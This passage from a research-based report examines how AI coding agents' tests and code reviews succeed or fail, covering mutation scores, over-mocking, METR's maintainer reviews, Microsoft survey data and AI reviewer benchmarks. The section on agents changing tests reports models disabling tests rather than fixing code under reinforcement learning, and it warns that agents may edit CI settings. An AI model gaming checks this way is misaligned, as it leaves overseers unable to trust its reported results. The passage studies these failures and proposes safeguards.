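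Those two tests would still miss the mistake the developer caught by talking to the manager. A program can measure how well tests catch mistakes by planting small faults in the code, one at a time, and running the tests on each faulty copy, called a *mutant*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. The table shows the price each mutant returns, with failures in bold.

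| Planted fault | Order of 150 (should cost 135) | Order of 50 (should cost 50) | Order of 100 (should cost 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ">=" becomes ">" | 135 | 50 | **100** |
| ">=" becomes "<" | **150** | **45** | **100** |
| 0.9 becomes 0.8 | **120** | 50 | **80** |
| 100 becomes 101 | 135 | 50 | **100** |

The tests at 150 and 50 catch two of the four mutants, so the mutation score is 50% despite full coverage. The test at exactly 100 catches all four.

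Coverage is weak evidence because it counts the code that ran, whether or not a test checked the result. If someone deleted the checks from every test in a suite with 100% coverage, coverage would stay at 100% but the mutation score would fall to zero. An agent can therefore reach a coverage target like Itaú's 90% without testing much.

A perfect mutation score has limits too, because it depends on which faults the program plants. If 100 became 99, all three tests would still pass, and someone spending 99.50 would get a discount by mistake. Another test, at 99, would catch that. Some mutants don't change the code's behavior, so no test can catch them. If all prices are whole numbers, for example, "at least 100" and "more than 99" mean the same thing. And if the manager also wanted to exclude gift cards and the agent forgot, the program would have no gift-card code to plant a fault in. Mutation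 testing is also slow, since the tests have to run again for every mutant, though a team can restrict it to changed lines.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 4,882 pull requests from agents. Existing tests covered 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java projects and 27% in Python projects. When agents changed both code and tests, their tests raised coverage of the added lines in only 36% of the Java pull requests and 23% of the Python ones. Human developers don't clearly do better. Milanese and colleagues also compared merged Java pull requests that agents had helped to write with others from the same projects. In the 95 projects they could build and run, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed code.

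Planted faults are also becoming a way to judge and improve the tests that models write. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, checks whether their tests catch deliberately broken code. On this benchmark, stronger models write fewer, more precise tests. Meta reported in 2025 that it had used a model to plant privacy faults in the code of its Android apps and then write tests to catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

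In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) used planted faults to train Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model much weaker than the best current ones. Before training, its tests accepted 30% of a set of incorrect fixes, and the median test contained no assertions, so it could fail only if the code crashed. In training, the model first imitated good repair attempts, then received rewards for correct fixes and for tests that caught faulty versions. Afterwards its tests accepted 13% of the incorrect fixes. They also accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 68%, so they hadn't simply become stricter.

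The trained model's tests caught 91% of planted faults of the kind it had trained on, but only 74% of the wrong fixes that other systems had produced naturally. Tests with a high mutation score will probably do somewhat worse against the mistakes an agent really makes.

### How agents' tests go wrong

A *mock* is a stand-in that replaces a real part of the program during a test. The shop's tests for password links shouldn't send real email, so a fake mail service that always reports success is reasonable. But if the agent also replaces the function that checks a link's age with one that always returns "valid", the test checks only that the page displays a form, and it would pass even if links never expired. Mocks also go out of date when the real part changes and nobody updates them.

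Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million saved code changes from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. They found mocks by looking for names such as "mock", "stub" and "fake", so the study can't show how many were unnecessary. They recommend putting rules about mocking in the configuration file that an agent reads when it starts, but Weber found that an agent may not follow a written rule for long. Planting a fault in the real age check is a more reliable way to catch over-mocked tests, because they will still pass.

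A test can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it passes with or without the change it is supposed to check. Mohsin and colleagues detect this by running the test on the changed code and again with the change undone. They had an agent use this check to choose among several attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agent solved 52.8%, while eight separate attempts by the model solved 46.8% and took more than twice as many steps. Without the undo check, the agent solved 47.4%. CI could run the same check on any pull request, but the agent would have to mark which tests are meant to show the change, because a test that guards old behavior, like the order of 50, should pass both times.

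Some tests that agents write print values more than they check them. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the statements in test files that agents wrote while fixing issues. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 lines that printed a value and 5 that checked one, and the other four models in the count also printed more than they checked. Printing lets the agent see what the code does, which may help it find the bug. But a printed value won't stop a later change that breaks the feature from being merged.

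Old tests can become useless without failing. Suppose the shop raises the discount threshold from 100 to 200. The test at 150 now fails, so the agent will notice it. The test at 99 still passes, but it no longer checks the case just below the threshold. A benchmark study that Milanese and colleagues cite found that Claude Code and two other agents could repair failing tests but did worst on outdated tests that still pass, because the agents react to failures.

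Evidence from real projects fits this but doesn't prove it. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, allowing for the size of each change. Pull requests with agent involvement were more likely than others in the same project to add tests, and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. The study doesn't show how many existing tests needed changing.

### When the agent changes the test

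An agent that can't make its code pass may edit or disable the test instead. Ahmed and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success, led advanced models to disable tests rather than fix the code. In their own experiment, the model was allowed to revise either its code or the test it had generated, so changing the test wasn't cheating. Among the 22 Claude fixes that passed after revision, the model had changed only the code in 18, only the test in 3 and both in 1. None of these studies measured how often agents tamper with a team's tests in everyday work.

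A blanket ban on editing or deleting tests would block legitimate work. When the shop raises its threshold to 200, someone has to change the test at 150. An older study of six Java programs, cited by Milanese and colleagues, found that developers deleted tests broken by a change more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested no longer existed.

A reasonable compromise is to keep approved tests in files the agent can't write to, as Dhruv and colleagues do with approvals, so that the agent has to ask if an approved test seems wrong. For the rest of the suite, CI can flag any pull request that deletes or disables a test or removes an assertion, so that a person looks at those lines first. The check should compare against the team's own copy of the tests, because an agent that can edit the tests may also be able to edit the settings that control which of them run.

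### Do tests make agents solve more?

On SWE-bench Verified, writing tests mostly doesn't seem to help the agent, which is a separate question from whether the tests tell a person anything. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Comparing different models is weak evidence, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files and telling Kimi and DeepSeek v3.2 not to.

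| Model | Instruction | Issues solved before (of 500) | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, although Kimi's result is also compatible with a real loss of about six percentage points. Without test files, Kimi read 49% fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models process and customers pay for. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 issues it had previously missed and failed on 27 it had previously solved.

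This doesn't mean teams should stop asking for tests. SWE-bench projects already have tests that the agent can run, and the benchmark ends when the agent submits its fix. Much of a test's value comes later. For example, the shop's old invitation test caught the one-hour limit.

Other trials have had different results. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) had agents build 20 web applications from written requirements, and every test-driven setup beat the plain one for both agents it compared. The applications were built from scratch and had no existing tests, which may be why new ones helped more. In some runs, though, wrong test results led the agent to repair working code and use up its allowance of feedback before it reached the real faults.

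In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried three sets of instructions on 100 SWE-bench issues, using a compressed version of the 30B model that Mohsin and colleagues later trained. With ordinary instructions, the model's fixes broke 6.1% of the tests that had passed before. Telling it to write tests first raised that to 9.9%. Adding a list of which existing tests cover which files cut the rate to 1.8%. The number of issues solved barely changed (31, 31 and 29). Alonso and colleagues conclude that an agent benefits more from being told which tests to check than from being given a procedure to follow.

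That is plausible, but the differences in broken tests come mostly from a few issues. On one Django issue, the test-first run broke all 352 tests and the ordinary run broke 4. Without that issue, the test-first runs would have broken fewer tests than the ordinary ones, 447 against 558. Two issues account for 390 of the 407 failures that the list seemed to prevent, and on one of them the agent submitted no fix. Under all three sets of instructions, 30% to 33% of fixes broke at least one test.

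### Passing the tests and still being rejected

Even good tests leave out much of what a project's developers want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers (the people who decide what gets merged) from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues in their own projects. The fixes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

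Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The maintainers accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. After the adjustment, they would still have refused about half.

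On average, the benchmark score was 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted share of fixes that maintainers would merge. METR also converted the results into task length, measured by how long a task takes a person. The task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a fix:

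- It didn't solve the problem, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could have caught many of the bugs and breakages, but tests are much less useful for detecting poor code, because a long-winded function can return the same results as a neat one. Maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes that passed the tests also changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing fixes to be functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many issues whose fixes had previously failed the tests got fixes that passed but were poorly written. The improvement with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

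Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because their author wrote them to check one particular solution. If the shop's test checks for the exact words "This link has expired", a page that says "Your link is no longer valid" will fail. This seems to have been a minor problem in METR's sample. The 31 fixes that failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of those issues.

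METR's setup put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments the way the agent in the shop did when the reviewer sent back its expiry check. But it also helped them, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Newer models probably do better, and METR doesn't claim that the refusals reflect a limit on what agents can do. A team that merges whatever passes its tests would also have merged the half that the maintainers rejected.

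## What do human reviewers catch, and how much can they read?

METR's maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, many of them because the code was poor. In code review, a person can catch such problems before the team merges a change. Review works only if someone reads the change carefully, and agents now write code faster than most people can read it.

### What review is for

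In the shop, a colleague noticed that the code checked a link's age at the wrong moment. Finding such defects is the best-known purpose of review. By reading the change, she also learned how reset links work, so she can fix them if the original developer is on holiday. Because she approved the change, she shares responsibility for it.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft to rank their reasons for reviewing code.

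| Reason | Share who ranked it first |
|---|---|
| Finding defects | 44% |
| Improving code that already works, for example by making it clearer | 39% |
| Finding a better solution | 17% |
| Keeping the team aware of changes | 9% |
| Passing on knowledge | 8% |
| Sharing ownership of the code | 6% |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have put several reasons first.)

Bacchelli and Bird also sorted 570 real review comments by subject. Improvements to working code made up 29% and defects only 14%. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 concerned errors of logic, such as a wrong condition, and 5 concerned security. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) used a broader definition of "defect" in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* and found a similar pattern. In 9 industrial and 23 student reviews, 75% of the defects reviewers found had no visible effect on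 the software's behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and change.

These counts don't prove that review is a poor way to find bugs, since one comment that catches a security hole can matter more than fifty about names. But reviewers miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, where 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that the project approved.

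Reviewers' main difficulty seems to be understanding the change. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of respondents said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said people who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper. Some interviewees admitted that they only look for obvious bugs in code they don't know. Others complained about colleagues who comment on formatting because it is easy and miss the real mistakes.

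Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, according to an early employee cited in *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018). Sadowski and colleagues also surveyed 44 engineers about a change that a colleague had recently reviewed. All 44 considered review at Google valuable, but only 2 said that the comments had found a bug.

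Good reviewers also know about code that the change doesn't touch. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects. At least 6.5% of the comments mentioned something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one, an agent had rewritten documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't changed. Farrag's method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar pattern, so it isn't clear that agents need these pointers more than people do.

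### What happens as changes grow

The usual advice to keep changes under 200 to 400 lines comes from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product, 2,500 reviews in all. CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* reports that the number of defects found per thousand lines fell sharply once a change passed 200 lines. It also fell when people read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and the recommendation was to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

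Smart Bear, which sold Cisco its review tool, did the analysis. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, and large changes may have had fewer per line to find because they often include a lot of routine code. The limits were also far from normal practice at Cisco. The reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, although a few very large reviews could account for much of that total.

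Among 9 million changes at Google from 2014 to 2016, the median change modified only 24 lines, and most changes had one reviewer. The median developer reviewed 4 changes a week, and developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

A controlled experiment cited in *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) gives better evidence that reviewers' attention runs out. The 106 participants reviewed a change spread over several files, and were 64% more likely to find a bug if it was in the first file than if it was in the last. For example, if they caught 40% of the bugs in the last file, they would catch about 66% in the first. Review tools normally list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how carefully people read it.

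Rahman and colleagues then analyzed 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that holds across the whole range, the odds are about half as high in a ten-file pull request as in a two-file one:

0.913⁸ ≈ 0.48.

Their results on bugs are harder to interpret. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. By this measure, over 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files had hidden bugs, compared with 35% in pull requests of ten files and over 59% in those of more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that small changes are often hurried patches to files that were already causing trouble. The measure is also crude, since it counts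 57% of all the files as buggy, so these results are a weak reason to aim for ten files.

The earlier calculation about small steps assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of the faults in a small change and 40% in one ten times as long. These studies support the assumption that the share falls as changes get longer, but none of them measured by how much.

Reviewers also seem to be giving each line less attention than they did before agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source projects for AI research and development. People kept reviewing about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with signs of it. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others. Some of this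 drop could be harmless, because the rate falls when changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments, and automated tools may already have dealt with the small points.

### Reviewers at Microsoft in 2026

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, November 2026) gives the most detailed account of what reviewers themselves have noticed. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and then surveyed 2,590. They don't name the company, but three of the four work at Microsoft, and Newman did the study as an intern there.

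They chose interviewees who had experienced the problem. Seventeen came from two large codebases, where Newman messaged the people who had commented on the most pull requests in the previous six weeks. Most of the other seven had recently posted comments that showed signs of AI help. For the survey, they emailed a random sample of 28,130 people who had commented on any of the company's code in the previous six weeks. The emails went out between July 29 and August 21. They used 2,590 responses (9% of those emailed), and 1,806 people (6%) finished the survey.

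In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Only 322 people answered this question, because the survey gave different people different sets of questions and asked about changes only of people who had worked as developers before AI wrote much code.

Interviewees gave two explanations for the shift. They said AI tools now fix many small faults before a person looks at the code, which leaves time for larger questions. They also said there is too much code to read line by line. The first is good news, but the second may just mean that people are reading less. The other answers suggest that both are happening.

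| Problem | Reviewers who meet it at least half the time | More often since AI | Less often since AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Too little evidence of testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Own review less thorough than wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra time spent on poorly explained changes | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
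| Code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author couldn't explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and being told that the AI did it and they had left it that way. Another tried to coach an author's agent through review comments, but the agent still couldn't do the job properly. That reviewer felt that responsibility had moved from the author to the reviewers. Reviewers used to read code less closely when its author had a good record, but that record is weak evidence about code the author may not have read.

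Subtle mistakes are damaging because the code looks finished. One interviewee recalled a change that fixed the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it.

All 24 interviewees had trouble keeping up with the volume of reviews. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up had become harder and 22% said easier. The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, which is enough time to read 2,400 to 4,000 lines at Cisco's rate of 400 lines an hour. One interviewee said he could produce five pull requests a day. If each had 300 lines, that would be 7,500 lines a week, or almost 19 hours of reading. By this rough calculation, one developer with an agent could use up all the reviewing time of two or three colleagues.

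Review is also serving some of its other purposes less well. Reviewing felt less like mentoring to 62% of respondents (19% disagreed), and 50% found it less useful for learning new ways to code. According to 44% (20% disagreed), authors discuss designs with reviewers less before writing the code, so design disagreements may not surface until the code is finished.

### What reviewers say helps

Newman and colleagues asked which practices had helped most, leaving out AI review tools. The table gives a selection.

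| Practice | Used it or saw it used | Picked it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A change must be ready, for example building without errors, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
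| The team assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The team trains reviewers or holds sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| The team holds meetings or sends messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

The last column favors common practices, because people are unlikely to recommend what they haven't seen. Assuming respondents chose only among practices they knew, as they did in the study's other rankings, about four in five of those who had seen training picked it, compared with two in three of those who had seen authors review first. Training may deserve more attention than its place in the table suggests.

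In a separate question, 57% of reviewers said they concentrate on selected parts of a pull request, and 36% said they judge how risky it is before deciding how closely to read. Being selective and setting aside more time came out as about equally helpful. Being selective is sensible if the reviewer picks the right parts. In the shop, that would mean starting with the code that checks a link's age and leaving the new wording of the email until later.

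The interviews and the survey disagreed in several places:

- Interviewees complained that authors ignored comments, repeated mistakes and showed less respect for reviewers' time. Survey respondents more often said that these problems had become rarer.
- Interviewees said that AI-written descriptions left out why the author had made a change. Among survey respondents, 47% said that descriptions lacked context less often than before.
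- Some interviewees said that AI-written tests could be vacuous. The survey showed no overall change in how often evidence of testing was missing.

Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior and had unusually heavy review loads, and that some worked on old codebases, where AI does worse. AI may also have led developers to include descriptions and tests with changes that used to have none, which would look like progress to most people even if the descriptions contain little information. That could explain why descriptions seem to have improved while more developers can't explain their changes.

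The survey can't show which practices work, because reviewers may like a practice without catching more bugs with it. Nobody compared how many bugs got through before and after a team adopted one. Respondents may also misremember what reviewing was like before AI. More than nine in ten of those invited didn't take part, which could bias the results either way. Annoyed reviewers may have been keener to answer, while the busiest may not have had time. Only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code became common, so the study provides little evidence about newer developers.

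### A causal account from 3,100 texts

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to explain how these problems cause one another. They began with GitHub pull request records, but these supported opposite conclusions. Agents' pull requests got either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counted as a reviewer or as the author.

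The trends were also mixed. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% to near the rate for human pull requests, about 14%. But another 2026 study, cited in the same paper, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

So they turned to what developers had written in public. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, and had language models pick out the relevant ones and label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. The researchers then built a causal model by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them. Its central chain starts with volume:

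1. Agents produce more code, but the number of reviewers stays the same.
2. Each reviewer reads less closely, partly to save time and partly from fatigue.
3. Reviewers catch fewer mistakes. They also learn less about the code, so they are less able to review the next change.

AI-written code makes this worse in two ways. It tends to look polished, so reviewers lower their guard. Often nobody worked out the reasons for it, so the reviewer has to reconstruct them before judging whether the code is right. Reviewers who distrust AI code, however, read it more closely and more slowly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that the team's expertise and rules, rather than AI, determine whether review gets better or worse.

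They present this as a theory to test. People who write about AI online are often early adopters or have something to sell, and a language model may have written some of the texts. The Microsoft survey fits the first two steps fairly well, since reviewers reported more code, more fatigue and shallower reading. It gives less support to the feedback in the third step. When respondents were asked whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, 43% agreed and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance.

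### Making a change easier to review

Most of the practical advice on code review predates AI coding tools. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers, in which the three biggest challenges were getting timely feedback, the size of changes and understanding the reason for them. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review.

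A pull request should do one thing. If the shop's agent also tidies up the login page while adding the time limit, the reviewer has to find the few lines that matter for security among dozens of others. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that such mixed changes make defects harder to find. Cisco's 200 to 400 lines is a reasonable upper limit, though the evidence for the exact number is thin. A pull request can also be too small. If it only records when the shop creates each link, the reviewer can't tell whether it records the right thing without knowing how the next pull request will use that record.

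**Description.** The reviewer can see what changed from the code, so the description should mostly explain why. "Add expiry to reset links" is accurate but doesn't help much. A better version might read:

> Reset links never expired, so anyone who got into an old mailbox could take over the account. They now stop working an hour after we create them. Links we have already sent have no creation time, so we treat them as expired. Please check that decision first.

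An agent can draft most of this if it has the specification, but it can't supply a reason that nobody wrote down. The last sentence tells reviewers where to start, because their attention runs out. Some Cisco programmers did something similar by adding notes to their code for reviewers. Reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes, which might mean that the notes made them less careful. Smart Bear checked 300 of these reviews and found that reviewers still argued with the notes, so it concluded that programmers were catching their own mistakes while writing the notes. Another possible explanation is that careful programmers were more likely to write notes.

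**Evidence of testing.** "All tests pass" is weak evidence when the agent wrote the tests. The author could add that the 61-minute test fails without the change, and describe what happened when they tried the feature by hand. If the shop's developer had opened a reset page, waited more than an hour and submitted a new password, the site would have accepted it, and the developer would have found the mistake before asking a colleague to review the code.

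## Can an AI reviewer stand in for a human one?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it. It can read every pull request within minutes, which busy colleagues can't. The best AI reviewers now find many bugs that people miss. But they are poor at deciding whether a change is correct, and their comments can draw a person's attention away from the rest of the code.

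### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

In the simplest design, the model receives only the changed lines and writes its comments in one pass. Newer reviewers are often agents that can explore the codebase first. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave each agent the pull request's title and description, the changed lines, and a copy of the codebase that it could search and run. A team can also supply the specification, its own coding rules and CI results.

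Some AI review tools attach each comment to a line and propose replacement code, which the author can accept. A reviewer can also return a score or a verdict, such as approve or reject. Yang and colleagues' agents returned a list of findings with the most serious first. With Claude Opus 5, their reviews took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average. Across all the models, the agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code, so an AI review doesn't replace tests.

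An AI reviewer doesn't replace fixed checks either. A *linter* is a program that compares code with a list of rules, for example that no variable should go unused. Linters and security scanners take little computing power and give the same answer every time, whereas an AI reviewer may comment on a problem in one run and overlook it in the next. A rule that must always hold, such as "no passwords in the code", therefore belongs in a fixed check, which can run in CI before the AI review. But an AI reviewer with the specification could have noticed that the shop's one-hour limit should apply when the customer submits the new password, which no linter could have detected.

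### How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

To measure how well an AI reviewer catches bugs, researchers take a bug that a project has already fixed, trace it to the pull request that introduced it, and ask the AI to review that pull request. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did this with 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The best systems, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of them. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, found only 8.1%, although the models that judged its comments rated 78% of them as useful. A team could easily like such a tool without noticing how many bugs it misses.

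Newer models do much better. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and counted a bug as found if it was among the agent's first five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, found 47.7%, and Claude Opus 5, from July, found 71.9%. This benchmark and the first contain different bugs, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but a gain of 24 percentage points in five months is large.

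The agents' detection rate fell by up to 25.5% on 800 bugs from two very large private codebases. One reason, which accounts for about a fifth of the drop, is that only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of the public ones. Finding the other private bugs required knowledge of other files or the project, or a test run. The agents also did worse on large pull requests and ones that mixed several kinds of change, much as people do.

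The agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both described behavior that the code didn't have, and every model accepted the claim. This matters more when an agent also writes the description, because it will probably describe the intended behavior rather than what the code does.

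### False alarms

Every pull request in these benchmarks contains a bug, so detection rates don't show what an AI reviewer does with a correct change. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. A reviewer that lists six possible problems every time will find many bugs, but people may soon stop reading its reviews.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026), two Amazon researchers, tested AI reviewers' verdicts rather than their comments. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 2,180 finished pieces of code to accept or reject. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewing models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected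 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Even the best reviewer's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code. Suppose 10 of a team's next 100 changes are wrong, and a strict reviewer rejects half of the correct changes and 65% of the wrong ones:

- Correct changes rejected: 90 × 50% = 45
- Wrong changes rejected: 10 × 65% = 6.5

About seven in eight rejections would be false alarms, and three or four wrong changes would still get through.

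This seems hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 5 finding 71.9% of bugs. One reason is that a reviewer listing findings can include the real bug among several false alarms, while a reviewer giving a verdict has to decide whether the code is correct. Another is probably that the errors in Cuadron and Gupta's wrong code were unusually hard to find, because the agents that wrote it had already tested it and declared it finished.

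The harm a false alarm does depends on who receives it. In a separate experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told agents that correct work had failed verification. The work was still correct after about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds that followed. Sending AI comments to the coding agent first may therefore do little harm, even if many are wrong. However, the agents were told only that something had failed, and a confident but mistaken correction could do more damage.

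### What authors do with the comments

The largest comparison of AI and human review comments is *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Over 95% of the AI comments proposed an improvement or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. AI reviewers rarely asked such questions, though reviewers need the answers to judge whether a change does what it was meant to do.

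Projects adopted 16.6% of the replacement code that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5% of what people proposed. The researchers sampled 383 AI suggestions that authors or other reviewers had answered but not adopted:

| Reason for not adopting the suggestion | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggested code was wrong | 28.7% |
| The author fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The suggestion was unnecessary, or the code already handled the problem | 16.4% |
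| The author said it was fixed, but no matching change appeared | 11.2% |
| The author preferred a different style or approach | 10.2% |

The adoption rate understates how often the AI's comments helped, because it doesn't count cases where the author fixed the problem another way. On the other hand, the sample leaves out suggestions that nobody answered, and 85% to 87% of conversations that an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. Human reviewers also propose replacement code much less often than AI reviewers do, probably when they are fairly sure of it, which would raise the human adoption rate.

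Other measurements vary widely. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that relative newcomers to a project acted on 16% of the valid comments they received, while the most experienced contributors acted on 3.3%. At Beko, a home-appliance maker, developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which cites the Beko figure, warns that a closed comment thread doesn't mean the fault was fixed. A developer can close a thread because the comment was wrong, or just to reduce the number of open threads.

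In Newman and colleagues' Microsoft survey, 45% of respondents said they frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't responded to, and 23% said they sometimes saw unanswered AI comments that they thought needed a response. Some developers had cut back their AI reviewer because it annoyed authors. One described running it without supervision until colleagues complained that it was far too wordy.

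### What happens when people read the AI's comments first?

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI comments simply add to what human reviewers find. In the study, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults, including wrong logic, duplicated code and misleading documentation. Some reviewers started from nothing, some started from a review by GPT-4, and some started from a review that listed every planted fault, which they believed an AI had written.

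Reviewers found a median of 50% of the faults whether they worked alone or started from GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had already pointed out 42% on average, so those who started from its review added little of their own. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

They also looked in fewer places. Reviewers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines between them, and those who had GPT-4's comments on 371, mostly lines that GPT-4 had mentioned. If they had searched as thoroughly as the unaided reviewers, and GPT-4's misses had been unrelated to theirs, they should have found about 71%:

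50% + (42% × 50%) = 71%.

AI comments didn't save time either. Even the reviewers with the perfect review took about as long as those without one, because they had to check each comment against the code.

GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. The experiment was also small, and its results are compatible with GPT-4's comments either halving or doubling the odds of finding a given fault. A better AI reviewer would give people a longer list of real faults to start from, but it might also make them more inclined to stop looking after that. Among the Microsoft respondents, 46% often worried that relying on AI was making reviews shallower.

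Showing people more AI output can also slow them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta tool that wrote a fix for each comment as a reviewer typed it. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw the fixes, but the slowdown disappeared once the tool showed them only when clicked.

### When the AI and the person miss the same faults

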